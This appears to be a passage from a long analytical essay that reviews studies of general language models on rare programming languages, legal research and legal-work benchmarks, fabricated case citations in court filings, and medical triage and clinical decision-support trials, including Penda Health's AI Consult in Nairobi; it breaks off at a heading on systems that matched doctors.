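Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on programming languages that hardly anyone uses. In one of them, *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted 684,596 public code repositories labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols, and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The best models solved all 80 short test problems in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the five rare languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so rarity is not the only cause of the low scores.

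In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let models edit files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone. With these tools it solved 79 out of 80, and 319 out of 320 across four rare languages. It usually wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, its Brainfuck score fell to 29 out of 80. The model had found a way to work in a familiar language rather than becoming fluent in the rare one.

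Weaker models did not benefit from having the method explained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also received some of the helper code that stronger models had developed. This is encouraging for transfer, because one system's methods can be given to another as software. But these agents, like AlphaZero in chess, could learn from harmless mistakes, because an interpreter immediately runs a faulty program and shows what went wrong. Few workplaces offer such safe and immediate feedback.

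### How an early objection has fared

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis, two well-known critics of the approach, replied that the name overstated what the models could do. A foundation, such as an operating system, has to work almost perfectly every time because people build other things on it. Marcus and Davis argued that large pretrained models could do nearly anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably. For example, given a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. They also wrote that such models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, so they could not convert rupees into kroner.

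The complaint about arithmetic and databases is out of date. Models now routinely write and run programs, and a currency conversion takes one lookup and one multiplication. Marcus and Davis did say that the models would fall short "on their own", and a calculator is outside help. But the difficult part was deciding when and how to use a tool, and the models have learned to do that. Marcus and Davis's phrase for what these systems did, "parlor tricks", also doesn't describe an agent that solves 319 of 320 problems in languages largely unfamiliar to it.

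Marcus and Davis's point about reliability has held up better, in a narrower form. The most reliable results above come from tasks in which the model could check its own work, and the remaining errors are concentrated where the task is rare or the answer is unlikely. They were therefore partly wrong to call the failures erratic and unsystematic, and testers can use the pattern. A hospital or law firm that has time to check only a few hundred cases will learn more from cases where its practice differs from what is common in public text than from a random sample.

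## Law: from the bar exam to legal work

Law should suit a pretrained model better than most professions do, because the training data already contain so much of what lawyers read. Law therefore cannot test whether models can work without domain data, but it is a good test of how well broad pretraining prepares them for legal work. Lawyers and testing companies have written increasingly realistic tests since 2023.

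### GPT-4 and the top 10%

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. Journalists and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two written exercises in which candidates use only the materials supplied. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the writing.

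GPT-4's percentile ranking was much less certain than its score. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The closest thing to a source was a footnote by the researchers who ran the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, and GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

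Martínez then used official averages, and the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, to compare GPT-4 with stronger groups:

| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 48th | 69th | 15th |

For the last group, the paper gives an overall figure of 48th in its abstract and 45th in its table. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the researchers had graded the essays, so the right-hand column is the least certain.

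The correction lowers GPT-4's rank, but GPT-4 still passes, which is a strong result for a model that had never handled a client's case. Its weak essays may reflect trouble with exam essays in general rather than a gap in legal knowledge, since it also ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an English literature exam and between the 14th and 44th on an English composition exam.

A larger problem is that the exam leaves out tasks that legal work requires. It tests general doctrine rather than the law of any particular state, and candidates don't have to find the current rule in Ohio, check whether a later court has overruled a case, or work out the legal question from a client's story. Human candidates also answer from memory, whereas GPT-4 had absorbed so much legal text that Martínez compares its position to taking the exam with the books open. Examiners can tolerate these omissions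 with human candidates because someone who has finished law school and passed the exam can usually look up a case too. They can't safely assume the same of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor were right to call the bar exam weak evidence of ability in practice, but the gap between exam and practice could come from missing legal experience or from faults that a model would show in any long piece of work.

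### Research with the books open

Looking up the law is easier to test than most of what the exam omits. Early chatbots did it badly. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues that asked models about federal court cases. The models hallucinated, meaning they presented invented or false content as fact, at rates ranging from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Companies then sold research tools that retrieve legal documents before the model answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading products and found that they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The lower rates suggest that retrieval helps a lot, but the two studies asked different questions, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the benefit.

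Neither figure shows how well a lawyer would have done, but in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers from an American firm answered the same 200 research questions as four AI products. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving half the marks for accuracy, 40% for sources and 10% for presentation. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the products between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT, the only general product, matched the three legal products' average accuracy of 80% but scored six points below them on sources.

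This is good evidence that a general model with a search engine can answer contained legal questions about as well as practising lawyers. The evidence for a lead over the lawyers is weaker, because the lawyers' answers were shorter and lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer, and because vendors could withdraw their products before publication. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten question types, and Vals AI thought they had an advantage on questions that needed context or a judgement across several sources.

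Partial marks can also hide serious errors, since a mostly correct memo may omit the one exception that decides the case. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes an answer only if it meets every criterion on a checklist, 9.4 on average, and every source it cites is genuine. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions about American law, spending around four hours on each. The researchers gave thirteen models web search, a database of court opinions and up to three hours per question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest passed 12.6%. With partial credit, Opus earned 85.4% of the available marks.

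When the researchers ran the models without tools, Opus got only 8.7% of the questions fully right, although it still earned 63% of the marks. Pretraining had evidently left it with a broad but patchy memory of the law. Its advantage over weaker models came mostly from finding and reading authorities, and the strongest models' scores fell the most when they had to answer from memory. The knowledge a lawyer builds up over years of reading cases matters less for a system that can read the cases each time, provided it can identify what to look for.

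Many of the remaining failures were serious. On average, the models' answers to 29.5% of the questions missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion, and these accounted for about 41% of all failures. Another 4.3% of answers met every criterion but failed because of a bad link, which is a clerical error in any profession, or because a source was not what the model had claimed. The models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, often conflicting ones, compared with 29.9% of the others. These questions look more like a test of legal judgement, but reconciling conflicting documents is also hard in accounting and history, so even this gap can't be attributed specifically to a lack of legal experience.

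Results also varied by subject, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. American family law is mostly state law, so the training text contains many versions of each rule. Models may favor the most common one, as GPT-4 did with letter ciphers. This explanation is a guess, but a tester could check it by comparing results for states with common rules and states with unusual ones.

Scores have since risen. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 55.29% for that model in September 2026. A score of 100% is not a reasonable expectation, because experts disagree about what counts as correct. When three attorneys graded a sample of answers, pairs of them agreed only about 88% of the time on whether a whole answer passed.

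### Whole assignments and the arithmetic of a perfect score

A junior lawyer's assignment is usually longer and vaguer than a research question. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 to test this kind of work. Each task begins with a short request, written as a partner would write it, and a folder of client documents with the legal issues scattered across several files. In one example, the model has to review the contracts of a company up for sale, find every clause that a change of owner would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on an expert's checklist, and the share of tasks it passes is called the all-pass rate.

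*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published that month, reported the first results, in which Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon was passing 27.08% on Vals AI's version, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show a fourfold improvement in six months. Vals AI had changed the software in which the models work, and Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. Under all-pass grading, a single impossible criterion makes a task impossible to pass. If those 17 were all in different tasks, about 14% of the 120 tasks were impossible before the correction. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs another version, which uses different judges and, since its latest update, gives no credit for any task that contains a serious hallucination.

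Comparisons within one benchmark version are safer, and they also show rapid progress. On the Vals AI board, GPT-6 Astra passed 7.08% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, passed 16.25%. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the two models scored 8.6% and 15.0% at their highest settings.

All these rates look dismal beside the share of individual criteria that the models meet. When the test began, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Most of this gap is arithmetic. If a model has a probability *p* of meeting each criterion, and errors occur independently, the probability of meeting all *n* criteria is

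P(all pass) = pⁿ

Harvey puts the average number of criteria at 50 per task. For Claude Fable 5 the formula then gives 0.936⁵⁰, or about 3.7%. A checklist of 62 items would bring it down to 1.7%. The table compares the formula, using 50 criteria, with the results for three models:

| Model and version of the test | Criteria met | Tasks passed if errors were independent | Tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
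| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis, July | 93.6% | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis v1.1 | 93.8% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI v1.1 | 96.3% | 15.2% | 27.1% |

The models pass more tasks than the formula predicts because their errors cluster. A model that misreads one contract can fail five criteria in the same report without affecting its other reports. Some matters are also harder than others. But differences in checklist length alone could produce much the same result, because longer checklists leave more room for error. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 80, the average would still be 50, and Claude Fable 5 would pass 13.6% of them with independent errors, almost exactly its actual pass rate. The excess over the formula's 3.7% is therefore not evidence that the model has mastered some areas of law and knows nothing of others.

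Strict grading also exaggerates changes in ability. With 50 criteria and independent errors, an improvement from 94% to 97% on each criterion raises the all-pass rate from 4.5% to 22%. To pass half the tasks, a model would need about 98.6% on each criterion. On these assumptions, Claude Fable 5 missed about three criteria in a typical task of 50, so someone who read only the all-pass rate would badly underestimate how much of the work it did.

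Whether those three omissions matter depends on what they are and who reads the draft. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that such models are already very useful without scoring near 99.9%, as long as an experienced lawyer supervises them. This is true if the lawyer can find the omissions in less time than it would take to do the work, which the all-pass rate doesn't measure. The leaderboards also list no human scores, so they don't show how often a good junior lawyer would meet all 50 criteria on the first attempt. It may not be often, since lawyers in the Vals AI study lost marks for brevity.

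Models may fail at legal work partly because of poor working habits. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These are correlations, but the differences are large given that the top score is 7.1%. Checking a draft helps in any office job, not only in law. Harvey found something similar in a harder test, where a model must search an enormous set of company documents for risks before a merger. A general model called GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria when it could delegate reading to copies of itself. After training on its own more thorough attempts, it met 60.1%, mainly because it had learned to delegate more of the reading rather than because it had learned more law.

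### The same model with legal preparation

If models fail for lack of legal experience, a version prepared for law should beat the ordinary version on the same test. OpenAI's Astra for Law does, but it is "not a new model" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and a search index of American cases, statutes and regulations to GPT-6 Astra. On 200 questions from Legal Research Bench, this version got 54% fully right, against 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. OpenAI chose the test and reported the scores, but a 15-point gap on 200 questions is too large to put down to luck.

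The advantage is smaller on Harvey's assignments, where the client documents are already provided. Artificial Analysis lists Astra for Law 6.2, the November version, at 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.0%. The difference is about seven tasks out of 120, which could easily be partly chance, and the share of criteria met was only slightly higher, at 94.4% compared with 93.8%. The general model gained 6.4 points between its September and November releases, slightly more than the 5.8-point gap between the two models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) again calls the product a "model configuration". The best-known legal model on these leaderboards therefore leads its general counterpart because of documents and instructions that OpenAI supplies from outside the model, which a developer can assemble without years of deployment in law firms.

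Harvey went further and changed a model's weights by training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for two months on about 1,750 simulated client matters. Some of the matters used material from human experts, but Harvey used no customer data. The resulting model, Harvey Tenet, passed almost twice as many of the benchmark's unseen tasks as the original, a gain of nine percentage points. It gained two points on a separate set of contract tasks.

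The nine points may overstate the effect of the legal training. Harvey also improved the software around the model, took the original model's score from Vals AI, and gave the training tasks the same structure as the test. Software alone can make a large difference. On another company's legal tasks, Kimi K3 without the legal training rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own system. On the hard portion of a test of professional reasoning, the trained model scored 36.8%, compared with 36.0% for the original, a difference within the margin of error.

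Even if discounted, the result is evidence against the strongest claim for pretraining, that a model needs no further material from the domain, because a capable general model still improved when it practised legal assignments. It is also evidence against the idea that this practice requires real clients' work, at least for reaching this standard on simulated matters. No one has yet published the comparison that would settle the question, in which one copy of a model trains on simulated matters, another trains on corrections from real ones, and both then work for a firm that neither has seen.

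### Invented citations

Courts see errors that benchmarks miss, because someone has relied on the model's answer. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, the research services Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake opinion's text, with links from its citations to other fake cases, and removed it a few days later.

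Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a public database of such cases in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

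Nobody can turn the total into an error rate without knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only when a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, so the total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Coverage is also better for the United States than for most countries. The recent fall is somewhat more informative, since use of AI has been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If courts are catching and reporting fakes as often as before, the rate of fakes per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the count.

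More legal experience would not obviously have prevented these errors. Models invent plausible case names the same way they invent medical references or historical quotations, and the remedy is to look up the source. Experienced people also fail to do this. UNC Law Library reports that lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the American cases, and people representing themselves for the rest. In one Kentucky case, a lawyer researched genuine cases and then asked ChatGPT to pick out the favourable arguments. Charlotin lists three invented cases and two misrepresented ones in that matter. A plaintiff in Indiana got permission to file an index verifying the citations, but the index contained more hallucinations.

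Software can check whether a cited case exists, and some courts now require filers to check this. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder. Hicks points out that AI's mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client, and spotting those requires understanding what the client wants and how the other side will reply. That understanding is closer to what lawyers learn in practice, and a drop in fake citations doesn't show how often AI makes these other mistakes.

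### Facts that a lawyer has already sorted

The tests also start after a lawyer has done part of the job. Lou and Shin distinguish legal reasoning, which is applying the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes getting the relevant facts out of a confused story and presenting them in a usable order. Benchmark questions omit irrelevant details and make the stage of the case clear. Lou and Shin therefore regard the scores as an upper bound on how well a model would serve someone without a lawyer. About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases that Americans file in state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

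Lou and Shin argue that people without legal training describe their problems differently from lawyers, and that models handle such descriptions badly. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges who did not know who had written them rated the lay drafts lower on the whole. Lay writers left out legally important details or mentioned them without making their purpose clear. In a 2025 study that Lou and Shin cite, models given incomplete requests filled in the missing facts with unstated assumptions and continued 41.1% of the time. Lou and Shin then rewrote multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions, to resemble lay accounts in two ways, and all three models they tested did worse.

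The second part may soon be out of date, since newer models could be better at eliciting the information they need. Harvey's tasks also partly answer the objection, because they give the model a vague request and a mix of important and unimportant files. Lou and Shin accept that existing benchmarks may be a reasonable guide for a law firm, where a lawyer can supply the facts and check the result. When a tenant facing eviction uses a model without a lawyer, the model also has to draw out the facts and check its own work.

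Of the failures in this field, not asking for missing facts is the most likely to reflect a lack of experience. Lawyers learn which facts clients tend to leave out by interviewing them and seeing what emerges later, and few of those conversations are public because they are confidential. But part of the skill is general, since good doctors and mechanics also notice when an account is incomplete. A tester could begin to separate legal experience from the general skill by deleting a decisive fact from each of several hundred legal questions and counting how often the model asks for it, then doing the same with questions about car repairs. If models asked for the missing facts about cars but not the missing legal facts, the problem would be a lack of legal experience.

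## Medicine: from licensing exams to patients and clinics

There is little direct evidence on how well a model can draw out the important facts of a legal problem from someone who doesn't know which ones matter. Researchers have tested the equivalent skill in medicine with thousands of people. They have also compared patient outcomes in working clinics with and without a language model checking clinicians' decisions.

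Exams no longer help much with either question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, where about 60% is enough to pass. Most other tests of medical AI also use written cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

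### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, then said what kind of care they needed and which conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

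Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as those using one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

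Some of the loss occurred because the models had too little information about the case. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In a sample of 30 conversations that the researchers read, 16 opening messages left out necessary information, and only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. The rest of the loss occurred after the model had given a useful answer. At least half of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition ended without the participant naming one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

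The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring does not explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

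Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 licensing questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In some cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. An exam question already contains the important symptoms and offers the right answer among a few choices, so it leaves out both of the points at which these conversations failed.

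Simulated patients were not much better as a guide. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results on each scenario were unrelated to theirs. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. This is a warning for developers who use simulated users in place of field data, although Bean and colleagues tested only one simple simulator. Someone could build a better one from the 2,400 real conversations they collected.

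GPT-4o was much more useful to people who gave it the whole case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 German students to diagnose three written cases with or without GPT-4o, and made sure that those using it entered every detail. Students with GPT-4o got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, students without it got 32.4%, and the model alone got 71.6%. The cases came from a public teaching site, so the model may have seen them in training. It also misled some students. In one case, 73.5% correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis before consulting it, but only 52.9% still gave that diagnosis afterwards.

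### Newer models, and models told to ask questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the study appeared. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers reply that tests of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Those tests are weaker evidence than a full repeat of the study with current models and human participants, which no one seems to have done yet.

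*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes one such test, of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. When friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases often changed, usually towards less urgent care. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people normally answer the product's follow-up questions rather than ask for a single verdict. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives that objection some support. It tested GPT-5.2 and other recent models on similar cases and found that the failure rate depended partly on how the tester posed the question.

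In other tests, models still both underestimated and overestimated how urgently patients needed care. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency and made major safety errors. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* compares successive ChatGPT models and reports that most never recommended self-care, even for harmless symptoms. Both results could be true if models tend to tell almost everyone to see a doctor soon, whether their symptoms are harmless or urgent. None of these tests had real people describing symptoms, so they can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed.

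Two Google experiments did involve real people, and they varied the model's instructions while keeping the model the same. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms to one of five versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were instructed to draw out more information, and their diagnoses were 28% more accurate on average. Versions that used the standard questions taught in medical schools included the right diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions.

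Of the legal errors, failing to ask for missing facts seemed the most likely to come from inexperience. In this experiment, a better instruction removed much of the equivalent medical error, so the model must already have had much of the ability needed to interview a patient. The result is limited because the researchers relied on participants to report their doctors' diagnoses, and scored the model's list rather than what people concluded from it. Better questions would not have helped the British participants who received a correct suggestion and ignored it.

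Instructing a model to ask questions also does not always work. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%. They also describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the testers cut the patient's history to a fifth of its full length, the models classed only 13.8% of cases as too early to decide, up from 5.2% with the full history. Deciding too early is less dangerous with the everyday illnesses that made up most of the Fitbit study than with a brain haemorrhage.

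*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions for a different task. In the study, 802 American adults used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a medical appointment, with either a minimal prompt or one that set out a series of steps. With the steps, 73.8% of those who answered a survey felt prepared, compared with 57.0% without them. Doctors who reviewed the conversations also preferred the structured version, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients'. A developer would therefore learn little from doctors' ratings about which patients felt prepared.

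### How Penda Health made a general model useful

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic records, which raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% but covered only some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda then turned to language models for the other conditions.

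In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent a clinician's notes to a model for comment. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses four or five out of five and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

The next version, AI Consult, ran automatically in the background and used GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The prompt contained a summary of the relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of minor and serious problems. The model checked the notes as the clinician wrote them and returned green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, or red for a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge.

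Penda spent much of its effort on problems that had little to do with medical knowledge:

- At first, the model checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it, so Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished each part of the form.
- The model gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. The warnings were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much. Penda relaxed the threshold while keeping missing vital signs red.
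- Clinicians reported that the model asked for tests their clinics did not offer, and Penda revised the prompt.
- Once many clinicians were using the tool together, it became too slow. Penda had not seen this in testing and rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.
- Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already collected medicine. Penda had to persuade them to write during the visit.

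Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at the end of January 2025. It also ran the tool invisibly for the other half, to see which warnings they would have received. During the first month, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, so seeing the warnings made little difference. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, discussed real cases with staff and told clinicians how their use of the warnings compared with their peers'. The unresolved rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% for the others. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

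The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Judging by the number of visits needed to prevent one error, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance.

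The coaching probably helped, but the study does not isolate its effect. Penda was still improving the software during the first month, and the reduction in test-ordering errors was slightly larger then. The reviewers saw only the notes, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write more could improve the ratings without improving care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

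Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 people at Penda's clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

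Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favours ordinary care.

These figures can point in different directions because the two groups of patients were not spread evenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted ratio allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

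| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi, if the clinicians with the tool saw a larger share of their patients at clinics with higher failure rates.

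The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it is too imprecise to show that the tool helped. The interval includes both a 45% reduction in the odds of failure and an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. On roughly the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, a trial might need more than 100,000, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves less room for any tool to improve outcomes.

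The effect on clinicians' work was clearer. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had the tool. But the tool did not measurably improve the use of malaria drugs or of antibiotics for fever.

Clinicians also left much of the model's good advice unused, as the British public had. The experts considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

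Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and follow harmful advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a separate safety study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where a model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of those recommendations, though no patient came to harm as a result. In Penda's first audit, reviewers had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the tool's responses had been harmful, the chance of finding none among the 99 that reviewers could assess would have been about one in 3,000. The reviewers must have applied different standards, or the systems differed considerably. A hospital should therefore be cautious about relying on an audit by the team that built the tool.

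### What the model supplied and what the clinics learned

Without training from any Kenyan clinic, GPT-4o had enough medical knowledge to find errors across the whole range of primary care, and it could interpret hurried notes. Penda supplied the national guidelines in writing. Penda had to discover when to interrupt a clinician, which problems justified an interruption, and how to get staff to take the warnings seriously. This mostly required calibrating the tool to local conditions and earning the staff's trust.

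Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise this as a loop of use and improvement inside one organisation. But the loop took about a year, far less than the two decades they describe for self-driving cars, and nothing from it went into the model's weights. The case is much more consistent with pretraining replacing most field experience than with it replacing all of it. The usual delay may be longer, because Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and already had a quality team and experience with automated advice.

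Another network of clinics could copy the timing of the checks and the coloured signals, but it would have to adjust the thresholds to its own practice and persuade its own staff to use the tool. A better model might shorten the adjustment. Penda could test this, because it can replace GPT-4o without rebuilding the tool and run the new model on live visits without showing its output to clinicians. It could then count how many inappropriate warnings remain before anyone changes the prompt.

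### Systems that matched or beat doctors

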